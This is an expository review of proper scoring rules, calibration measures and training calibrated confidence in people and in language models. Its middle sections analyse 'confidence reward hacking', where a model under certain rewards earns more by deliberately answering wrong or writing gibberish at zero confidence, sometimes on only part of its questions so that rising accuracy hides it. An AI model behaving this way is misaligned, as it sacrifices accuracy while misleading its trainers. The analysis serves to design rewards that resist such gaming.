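# Training Calibrated Confidence with Proper Scoring Rules in People and in Language Models

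## Scoring rules, calibration and the two kinds of training

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that a person or system can expect the best score by stating what it really believes. A meteorologist published the best-known rule in 1950 to score rain forecasts. Psychologists soon used such rules to teach people how confident to be in their own answers, and since 2024 AI researchers have also used them as rewards in training language models. In each case, the goal is for about 90% of the answers that a learner gives with 90% confidence to be right.

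It is harder to tell whether the training works. A learner may improve only on the practice questions. It may find a way to score well without judging its own knowledge any better, or its answers may get worse while its confidence becomes better calibrated.

Stated confidence is the probability someone gives to an answer ("Lima, 80%") or an event ("rain tomorrow, 30%"). Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, define it over the long run, so a calibrated person who says 80% on many occasions is right on 80% of them. Someone who is right on only 70% of them is overconfident, and someone who is right on 95% is underconfident. A single miss at 70% confidence doesn't show overconfidence, because a calibrated person gets three in ten of those answers wrong. For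 a whole test, overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from the psychologists Liberman and Tversky, in which a doctor gives every newborn a 0.5 chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from the forecast. The doctor lacks discrimination, which many authors call resolution. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities when an event is going to happen than when it is not. For answers to questions, it means higher confidence in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

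### The Brier score and the log score

Forecasters in the 1940s often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "playing the system" and proposed a score that would give no reason to do it. Write q for the stated probability and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and x = 0 if not. The Brier score is

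(q − x)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier originally added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

The proof that the score is proper takes one line. Suppose someone believes that the probability is p and states q. The score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

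p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. Misstating a belief raises the expected score by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the believed one.

The log score goes back to a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1951 and published the next year. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of that paper, offers a method for getting people to estimate probabilities accurately and connects it with information theory. The score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Higher scores are better here, and zero is perfect. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is positive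 when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score is highest at q = p.

Some rules that look sensible fail this test. One is the distance between q and x without the square. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1, so this rule rewards people for claiming certainty they don't have.

Suppose someone answers ten questions, states 0.9 confidence in each answer, and gets seven right. The table compares their score with the score they would have earned by stating 0.7.

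| Stated confidence | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Mean Brier score | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |

The Brier scores differ by 0.04, which is (0.9 − 0.7)², in line with the proof. The average log penalty is also lower for 0.7 (0.61) than for 0.9 (0.76).

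The averages don't show how little a learner can tell from any one question. On each of the seven right answers, the overconfident statement drew a smaller penalty than the accurate one, 0.01 against 0.09. It did much worse on the three wrong answers, but a learner who looked at one result at a time would usually see overconfidence rewarded. If the true rate is 70%, it takes about 84 questions before the expected extra penalty for saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 is twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling a difference from luck. Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same difficulty in early simulations. They imagined a person who says 0.2 where 0.35 would be correct and 0.8 where 0.7 would be. On a test of 100 items, such a person could have as much as an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated.

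The Brier and log scores belong to an unlimited family. The statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 what its members have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, made the description rigorous. Treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better, and plot what an honest forecaster expects to earn against the forecaster's belief. For the Brier score with a minus sign the curve is −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl that is level with zero at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. Stating q amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the bowl at q, and the height of that line above the true belief is the expected reward. At a belief of 0.7 the bowl stands at −0.21, while the line that touches it at 0.9 passes below, at −0.25. These are the two averages from the table. A tangent to a bowl lies beneath it everywhere except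 at the point of contact, so any statement other than the true belief loses something. Every bowl-shaped curve yields a proper rule in this way, and every proper rule comes from such a curve. (Statisticians say "strictly proper" when the honest statement beats all others and does not merely tie with some of them. Both scores here are strictly proper.)

The choice of rule matters most near certainty. When a wrong answer's confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its Brier score only rises from 0.98 to 0.998, but its log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 and has no lower bound. Savage had heard people raise this unlimited penalty as a fatal objection. He replied that in practice one can simply forbid probabilities below about one in a thousand. Sono (2006) quotes this reply in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's 1971 paper.

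### What goes into a Brier score

A mean Brier score of 0.25 may come from bad calibration, from poor discrimination, or from questions that were hard to call. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter route to the result. First, group the answers by stated confidence and replace each stated figure with the share of that group that was in fact right. The amount by which the mean score falls is the calibration term. Next, replace all of those figures with a single one, the overall share right. The score rises again, and the rise measures discrimination. What remains is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall rate. That remainder is the outcome variability. So

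mean Brier score = calibration term − discrimination + outcome variability

If group k holds n_k of the N answers, with stated confidence q_k and share right a_k, and if a is the overall share right, then

- calibration term = Σ (n_k / N)(q_k − a_k)²
- discrimination = Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)²
- outcome variability = a(1 − a)

A good forecaster has a small calibration term and a large discrimination term.

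If the person in the example says 0.6 on ten more questions and gets five right, 12 of the 20 answers are right overall, so outcome variability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The calibration term is the average of 0.2² and 0.1², which is 0.025. Discrimination is only 0.01, because the two groups, at 70% and 50% right, are both close to the overall 60%. The mean score is 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.255, and most of it is outcome variability, which doesn't depend on the confidence the person stated.

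Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, shows that the raw score can mislead. Diagnostician A has a mean score of 0.13 and Diagnostician B has 0.23, so A looks better, since lower scores are better. But only 10% of A's patients had the disease, against 45% of B's, and it is easy to score well when a disease is that rare. Subtracting outcome variability, which is 0.09 for A and about 0.25 for B, shows that A's own contribution made the score worse by 0.04 while B's improved it by 0.0175, so B is more skilled. Yates also thought that researchers gave calibration too much attention, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

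A good argument for that view is that anyone with a forecaster's past record can correct the calibration afterwards. If events the forecaster gave a probability of 0.9 have happened 70% of the time, a reader can treat "0.9" as 70%. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that a person who knows nothing about the weather can outscore a miscalibrated weather forecaster under any strictly proper rule by relabelling that forecaster's own predictions. Relabelling cannot repair poor discrimination, such as that of the doctor who always says 0.5, as the forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert point out. The case for training calibration therefore rests on situations in which nobody keeps the record or the old record no longer applies.

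A weather forecaster cannot control outcome variability, because it depends on the weather. In a quiz, the "event" is that the learner's answer is right, so outcome variability depends on the share of right answers, and therefore on what the learner knows. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling this term "knowledge" when people choose between two options.

### Two other measures

Papers on language models report two other measures alongside the Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study that trained a model with a Brier term in its reward, reports both. One is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence (ten in that study). ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For the twenty questions above, it is the average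 of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15.

ECE doesn't measure discrimination, so the doctor with the newborns would score a perfect zero. It also depends on the choice of bins. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and are all right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 70% of the time, confidence and accuracy both average 0.85 and the two errors cancel. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer answers, and a bin with one answer can only be 0% or 100% right. Siegert adds that binning continuous forecasts stops the terms of Murphy's formula from summing exactly to the Brier score.

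AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The twenty questions contain 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 35 pairs and ties in 46, so AUROC is 58/96, or about 0.60. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.6 as 0.5 would reduce ECE to zero without changing AUROC. Unlike ECE, which can miss poor discrimination, AUROC can miss poor calibration. A learner who states 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC, but relying on that confidence would be dangerous.

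### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Stone and Opel report overconfidence where people get roughly 50–70% of the questions right, underconfidence at roughly 80–100%, and the best calibration in between. In Lichtenstein and colleagues' data from 16 experiments and sub-experiments with two-option questions, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people evidently notice that some tests are harder but don't adjust their confidence enough.

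The pattern could be an artefact of how the questions were sorted. If a researcher classes questions as "hard" because people got them wrong, some may only look hard because those people were unlucky. The same team had also taken its hard and easy items from one long mixed test, where the contrast between items could have affected the answers. To check, they built separate tests of 50 hard and 50 easy items from questions they had used before, and gave them to two new groups of 48 and 45 people. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before. The pattern is therefore real, but its cause remains unsettled. If stated confidence is partly random, its average will change less than accuracy does, and some of the effect will appear without any bias in judgment.

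Whatever its cause, the effect can make a training programme look better than it is. In one of the studies under review, people who had seen labelled samples of European and American handwriting identified 71% of new samples correctly, against 51% for people who had seen them without labels. The trained group was also much better calibrated. But the training had taught them about handwriting, and their higher accuracy moved them into the range where calibration is usually best. The investigators attributed the improvement in calibration to this. Similarly, if a language model assigns 0.95 confidence to every answer and its accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, its overconfidence falls from 0.55 to 0.35 even though it has learned nothing about confidence.

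### How a person learns and how a model learns

Stone and Opel distinguish several kinds of feedback that a person can receive after making a judgment. Outcome feedback is whether a particular answer was right. Performance feedback describes the person's judgments as a whole, for instance with a mean Brier score or a calibration graph. Environmental feedback is information about the subject matter, such as the fact that high fever goes with pneumonia. Performance feedback contains nothing that would help a doctor tell a pneumonia patient from a healthy one, so on the face of it, it should improve calibration and leave discrimination unchanged.

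A calibration graph plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Someone who said 0.9 and was right 70% of the time sees a point well below the line. From this summary of many answers, they can work out what is wrong and decide to say 0.7 in future whenever 0.9 comes to mind. Savage thought that most people would not understand a scoring rule stated in squares or logarithms, and recommended showing it as a table or graph. He still had high hopes for this kind of practice. In the passages that Sono reprints, he reports a general feeling among those who had tried it that frequent practice helps a person "to combat vagueness". He admitted that the claim might be difficult to test and that he had done no practical work in the area.

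A language model writes a reply piece by piece, with no such moment of decision. It draws each piece at random from probabilities determined by its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, the model produces several replies to a question with a known answer, and a program marks each one. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make replies with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. This repeats over thousands of questions.

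The usual choice is a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and does not penalize a wrong one. "I do not know" also gets 0, so guessing can only help. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so "Lima, 95%" and "Lima, 55%" get the same score.

Verbalized confidence is a percentage that the model writes in its reply. One could instead measure confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. But a model that reasons in writing has generally settled on its answer before it reaches the answer line, according to the same study, so this probability is high whether or not the answer is right. A program can also score verbalized confidence exactly as a psychologist would score a student's.

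Suppose the reward includes the negative of the Brier score, and the model states 0.9 confidence on a kind of question that it gets right 70% of the time. Each right answer pushes its stated confidence up slightly, and each wrong one pushes it down. The push is proportional to the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, so it is 0.1 upward for a right answer and 0.9 downward for a wrong one. With seven right answers in ten, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones, and the stated confidence falls until they balance at 0.7. A person can see their results averaged in a graph, but the model is given no such summary, and the averaging happens through the updates to its weights. If the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, the same pushes will lead it to state the same confidence for every question.

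Most experiments on people use a different question format from those on models. A psychologist typically offers two options, asks the person to pick one, and accepts a confidence between 0.5 (a pure guess) and 1. The model in Damani and colleagues' work writes its own answer and can report any confidence from 0 to 1. It can therefore choose an answer and give it a confidence near zero, whereas in the proofs above the event was fixed and the forecaster chose only the number.

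## What the mathematics says a scored answerer will do

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting honest confidence gives the best expected score once the answer is fixed, but the rule gives no reason to look for a good answer. Suppose a student is scored by the negative of the Brier score and is 70% confident that the capital of Peru is Lima. Writing "Lima, 70%" scores −0.21 on average. Writing "Paris, 0%" scores 0, the highest possible score, and honestly reports the student's confidence in that answer. The student therefore does best by deliberately answering wrong, even though the scoring rule is proper.

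*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The term also covers refusing to answer, if the marker counts a refusal as wrong. Simple algebra shows which rewards allow it. The algebra describes the best strategy for an answerer that knows its own chances of being right. A real person or model may not find that strategy.

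### Four rewards compared

Let p be the chance that the answerer's best answer is right. Damani and colleagues point out that a written answer is either right or wrong, so p reflects what the answerer is able to work out. The answerer can always give a worse answer on purpose, even gibberish with no chance of being right. The four rewards below are all proper, so the best confidence to state is p itself, and we only need to work out the expected reward for stating it at each value of p.

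With a calibration-only reward based on the Brier score, an honest answerer with probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. This average is highest, at zero, when p is 0 or 1, so an answer that is certain to be wrong earns as much as one that is certain to be right, and any uncertain answer earns less.

Adding 1 for each right answer adds p to the average. That gives the combined reward of Damani and colleagues:

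p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises all the way from 0 to 1, so a better chance of being right always earns more.

Now keep the bonus at 1 but count the Brier score twice:

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With the bonus and the log score, the average is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The two logarithmic terms add up to minus the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that is largest (about 0.69) at p = 0.5. The full sum is negative below about p = 0.648.

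| Reward | Average at honest confidence | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −p(1 − p) | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness plus Brier | p² | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 2p² − p | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus log score | p − entropy of p | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.30 |

A gibberish answer given with zero confidence earns 0 under all four rewards, so a negative number in the table marks a question on which giving up scores higher than an honest attempt.

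Giving up stops being the better choice at a higher p than the one where the average score starts to rise. With a penalty of twice the Brier score, the average falls until p = 0.25, then rises and reaches zero, the score for giving up, at p = 0.5. With the log score, it starts to rise at about p = 0.27. A learner that only tried small changes in strategy would therefore become more accurate if it started at p = 0.4 and less accurate if it started at p = 0.2. If it happened to try answering "Unknown, 0%", that would score higher than an honest attempt from either starting point.

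A model can sometimes raise its reward by giving up only part of the time. Suppose it can get 30% of a certain type of question right, and its reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus twice the Brier score. It could try on one question in three, write gibberish on the others, and state 0.1 every time. It would then be right 10% of the time, so a calibration graph would show nothing wrong, and its average reward would rise from −0.12 to −0.08. Tan and colleagues use a similar mixture to show why a reward that sometimes falls as p rises is unsafe. They also warn that a model may give up on only some questions. If it improves on the rest, overall accuracy can rise during training and hide the problem.

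### How large the bonus must be

Damani and colleagues give a general condition for when a bonus is large enough. Write S(q,1) for the penalty on a right answer stated with confidence q, S(q,0) for the penalty on a wrong one, and λ for the bonus. An honest answerer expects

W(p) = λp − pS(p,1) − (1 − p)S(p,0)

Suppose its chance of being right rises by a tiny amount d. In a share d of cases a right answer now replaces a wrong one. Each replacement gains the bonus λ and changes the penalty from S(p,0) to S(p,1). The honest answerer also raises its stated confidence by d, but this has almost no effect. The stated confidence was already at its best value, and near the top of a smooth hill a small step hardly changes the height. So the slope is

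W′(p) = λ − [S(p,1) − S(p,0)]

Honest reward never falls as p rises if, and only if, S(p,1) − S(p,0) is at most λ for every p. In words, the bonus must cover the most that an answerer could save in penalties by being wrong instead of right at the same stated confidence. (The condition in the paper is correct, but the signs slip in two lines of its printed proof.)

For the Brier score, the gap is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. It is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Counting the Brier score twice doubles the gap, so a bonus of 2 would then be enough. For the log score, the gap is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. It has no upper limit, so no finite bonus can cover it.

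### Where the log score goes wrong

Damani and colleagues correctly conclude that a bonus works with any bounded proper rule, but that condition is stricter than necessary. Instead of splitting the reward into a bonus and a penalty, Tan and colleagues work directly with f(q), the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q), the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair non-hackable if honest confidence always earns the highest expected reward, and if that reward never falls as the probability p of being right rises.

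At the honest confidence p, a tiny increase in stated confidence must neither gain nor lose on average, so pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0. The two slopes must then share a common weight v:

f′(q) = (1 − q)v(q) and g′(q) = −q·v(q)

The weight, which cannot be negative, measures how heavily the rule penalizes misstatements near q. For the Brier score it is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. For the correctness-only reward it is 0, because stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. Tan and colleagues call that reward "weakly" non-hackable, since an honest statement earns the same reward as any other.

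The reward for right answers therefore never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for wrong answers never rises. The gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence, so the only remaining condition is that a right answer at near-zero confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this condition, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. The combined reward just meets it, because both earn 0. If the combined reward used twice the Brier score, the right answer would again earn −1, and if it used the log score, the right answer's reward would fall without limit as confidence approached zero.

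The log score discourages honest effort because its penalty on a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, not because of its unlimited penalty on confident errors. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues study keeps only the unlimited penalty on confident errors. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so at zero confidence both earn 0. The average reward for honest reporting is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does and is 0.05 when p is 0.3.

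Clipping the stated confidence limits the log score's penalty, so a finite bonus can offset it. If nobody may state a confidence below 1/203 or above 202/203, the largest gap in log score is ln 202, or about 5.3, and a bonus of that size covers it. Savage's limit of one in a thousand would require a bonus of about 6.9. Tan and colleagues instead keep the bonus at 1 and shrink the log term to about 0.19 of its usual size. Clipping works only if the bonus is large enough relative to the log term. With a full-sized log term and a bonus of only 1, a slightly better answer still earns less when the chance of being correct is below about 0.27.

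Limiting a model to certain confidence values, such as whole percentages, does little harm to honesty. Tan and colleagues prove that one of the two permitted values on either side of the true chance is always a best choice.

The bonus dates back at least to *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), in which Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for test scores under which any student, however weak, would do best by reporting honest probabilities. They found that rewarding honesty required "a certain minor modification" when students supplied their own answers instead of choosing from printed ones. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the student lists one or more answers with a confidence for each, and earns a constant extra reward if the right one is on the list. A language model that writes one answer and one confidence is like a student who lists a single answer. The 1966 paper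 also contains a truncated log score.

### Exams with penalties for wrong answers

Examiners have a more familiar way to discourage guessing, which is to take marks off for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend it for testing language models. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

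p > L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a blank earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a 3-point penalty makes it worth answering above 75%. A test can set the same threshold, t, without a penalty by giving 0 points for a wrong answer and t points for a blank. Most tests of language models score wrong answers and blanks the same, so their threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues cite a test of factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three times in four, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

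They add that the penalty should appear in the question, which they call an open rubric. A suitable threshold depends on the stakes, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. When the penalty is given, a model can adjust to it, as students do.

An exam with one penalty reveals only whether the answerer's confidence is above or below one threshold. To get a number, imagine entering the same question in many exams, each with a different threshold t. The answerer writes an answer and a confidence q. A clerk then hands in the answer in every exam whose threshold is below q and leaves a blank in the rest. An answerer who overstates its confidence ends up in exams whose penalties are too heavy for it. One who understates it misses exams that were worth sitting. If w(t) is the weight of the exam with threshold t, the totals are

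f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt

Tan and colleagues, extending a construction from two earlier papers, prove that every such mixture of exams is non-hackable. They also prove the converse, that every non-hackable reward is such a mixture plus a fixed amount for a right answer and another, no larger, for a wrong one. Effort is rewarded because a better chance of being right raises the average mark in each exam the answerer enters, and a blank never loses marks.

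The weights 2(1 − t) give f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², which is the combined reward of correctness plus Brier. These weights count lenient exams, those with low t, more than strict ones. Equal weights for all thresholds give the reward from the previous subsection, q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The Brier score alone is the combined reward minus 1 for every right answer. Because of that subtraction, a wrong answer given with confidence 0 scores the same as a right answer given with confidence 1.

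A designer may want a model to give up on some questions, such as those where a wrong guess would spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues show how to shift the two rewards by constants so that honest reward decreases as confidence rises to a chosen level, then increases beyond it. As with the doubled Brier score, though, this turning point is lower than the confidence at which an honest attempt begins to beat giving up. If the combined reward is shifted to turn at 0.25, an honest attempt beats giving up only from 0.5 upward.

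### Which error is cheaper

Under every proper rule, stating the true chance minimizes expected loss, but the rules differ in how much they penalize missing it. The extra expected loss from stating q when the chance is p is the integral, between p and q, of the weight v times the distance from p. A constant weight, as in the Brier score, penalizes overstating and understating by the same amount equally. A weight that rises with confidence penalizes overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and a falling weight penalizes it less.

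The table shows the loss for an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the stated confidence is 0.2 too low or 0.2 too high. The last row comes from a family of rules that Tan and colleagues designed to be lenient on overconfidence. Its f(q) and g(q) are those of the member with k = 4, whose weight is proportional to 1/(0.25 + q).

| Rule | Loss from stating 0.5 | Loss from stating 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
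| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log score | 0.082 | 0.154 |
| Equal weight on all exam thresholds | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| Family lenient on overconfidence (k = 4) | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The log score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence only when an answer is more likely right than wrong. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, for example, understating that chance as 0.1 gives a higher expected loss than overstating it as 0.5.

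If a perfectly rational answerer thinks its chance of being right is either 0.6 or 0.8, and both seem equally likely, its best statement under any proper rule is 0.7, because expected reward depends only on the average chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that an answerer who is unsure of its own chances will lean towards the error that is penalized less, but this lean appears when an answerer cannot hit the number it aims for. Someone whose stated confidence lands 0.2 above or below the target at random should aim a little to the side where misses are penalized less. A language model draws its stated confidence at random and may not be able to represent its chances exactly, so the shape of the rule could affect the confidence it states.

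### Whether calibration is worth aiming for

All of this assumes that calibrated confidence is worth training. Several statisticians and philosophers doubted this in the 1980s. Part of their argument starts from what an ideally rational forecaster would believe about its own calibration.

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The proof assumes that the forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose days are selected by any method that doesn't depend on outcomes still to come, such as taking every day with a forecast near 30%. The forecaster must be certain that, if the selection goes on for ever, the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days among those selected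 will shrink to zero.

The result implies that a coherent forecaster must treat even a long record of one-sided errors as extraordinary luck. For example, a forecaster in Denver states a temperature each evening that she judges the next day's maximum equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Over many years, the maximum exceeds her figure on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that her forecasts are too low, but each forecast already took account of everything she knew at the time, including the earlier misses. Correcting tomorrow's figure because of the record would mean giving one event two different probabilities on the same information.

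Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, concluded that long-run calibration is "otiose" for forecasters who get feedback. Each coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated, so calibration cannot show that one coherent opinion is better than another. Coherence itself requires very little. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of a perfectly coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

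People usually answer all the questions in a quiz before learning any results, which raises a different difficulty. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. If the answers to a hundred questions all depend on one disputed date, a person who is 70% sure of the date should state 0.7 for every answer, yet will get all of them right or all of them wrong. Either way, they will look badly calibrated through no fault in their judgment. Seidenfeld similarly held that calibration surveys are useless unless they account for such connections between questions.

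Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspected that the many findings of overconfidence were sound. But they saw limited practical value in studies of calibration and wrote that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". The remark carries some weight because Sarah Lichtenstein was the first author of the field's standard review.

Dawid took the theorem as a reason to doubt coherence, not calibration, because coherence requires forecasters to be certain that they are calibrated, and no realistic forecaster is. He argued that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system's and change them when they clearly fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Dawid added that the dilemma would be harmless if the forecaster were a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users can modify or discard it when its predictions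 conflict with reality. A language model in training is such a system. People are not ideally coherent either, and they can also learn from a record of their mistakes.

Seidenfeld's remaining objection applies to anyone who would reward calibration directly. Over a short run, a calibration score is improper, because forecasters can expect to score better by replacing their real opinions with an average. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 0.9 chance on five of the next ten days and a 0.1 chance on the other five, independently. If the forecaster states these beliefs, the calibration error in Murphy's formula will average 0.018, because the share of wet days in each group of five varies by chance. Stating 0.5 for all ten days halves the expected error to 0.009, because the share over ten days varies less, but the forecasts then leave out everything the forecaster knows about the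 individual days.

This is a good argument against using calibration error as a reward, but it does not apply to proper scores. The honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.09, while saying 0.5 every day gives 0.25, and lower is better. A proper score also rewards discrimination, because the expected reward for honest answers, plotted against confidence, is bowl-shaped. Honest confidences that vary around an average therefore receive a higher expected reward than stating that average every time.

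Two perfectly calibrated models that each get 60% of their answers right can earn different combined rewards. A model that states 0.6 on every question earns 0.6² = 0.36 on average. A model that states 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest earns (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. The difference of 0.09 equals the variance of the second model's confidence, and the Brier score alone would give it the same advantage. A proper score therefore rewards an answerer for distinguishing its better answers from its worse ones, which calibration error does not.

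An answerer can also improve its discrimination by giving wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the second model writes gibberish with zero confidence on the harder half of the questions. It stays perfectly calibrated, and because the deliberately wrong answers are easy to recognise as wrong, its AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.95 and its Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.045. Its accuracy, however, falls from 60% to 45%. This raises the average reward from 0.30 to 0.36 if the reward counts the Brier score twice, but lowers it from 0.45 to about 0.41 under the combined reward. Better calibration and discrimination after training are therefore good news only if accuracy has not fallen.

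## Laboratory experiments that gave people feedback on their confidence

Most laboratory experiments on confidence use a two-option format, which prevents people from deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. People in these experiments are usually overconfident, and psychologists have tried to correct this by showing them their own results.

Stone and Opel cite a 1958 experiment by the psychologists Adams and Adams as early evidence that performance feedback improves calibration. Adams and Adams published another experiment in 1961, and Pulford and Colman (1997) report in *Overconfidence* that giving people information about their calibration again improved it. People who were deliberately learning material also became better calibrated over 16 trials without any feedback from the experimenters, while people who merely saw the material did not. Pulford and Colman suspect that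 the learners were keeping track of their own results.

### Eleven sessions of 200 questions

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the most intensive training, with 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. For each question, participants picked one of two answers and stated their confidence in it. After each session they received a calibration graph, their mean Brier score, the calibration term of that score and their overconfidence, and a researcher discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Nobody told them which answers were right, so they could not improve by learning the facts.

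Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which shortened the training to three sessions. Discrimination did not improve. When the researchers tested the trained participants on other kinds of probability judgment, the training helped modestly on several tasks and not at all on two.

About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why these people needed no training or why it worked as well as it did for the others. The two experiments together trained only 24 people. Pulford and Colman object that the 12 people in the 11-session group were acquaintances of the experimenters, and that nobody receives such detailed statistics in everyday life. The second objection bears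 on how people become calibrated outside the laboratory, but it doesn't count against the training itself.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) retested 15 of the trained people, three to six months after the short course or a year after the long one. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight experts, including themselves, who had studied overconfidence in others. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two events happened first.

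| Group | Share right | Overconfidence | Calibration term | Answers given at 100% | Share of those right | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +0.057 | 0.0118 | 22.4% | 85% | 0.37 |
| Trained | 68% | −0.029 | 0.0055 | 9.6% | 96% | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −0.068 | 0.0100 | 7.7% | 97% | 0.60 |

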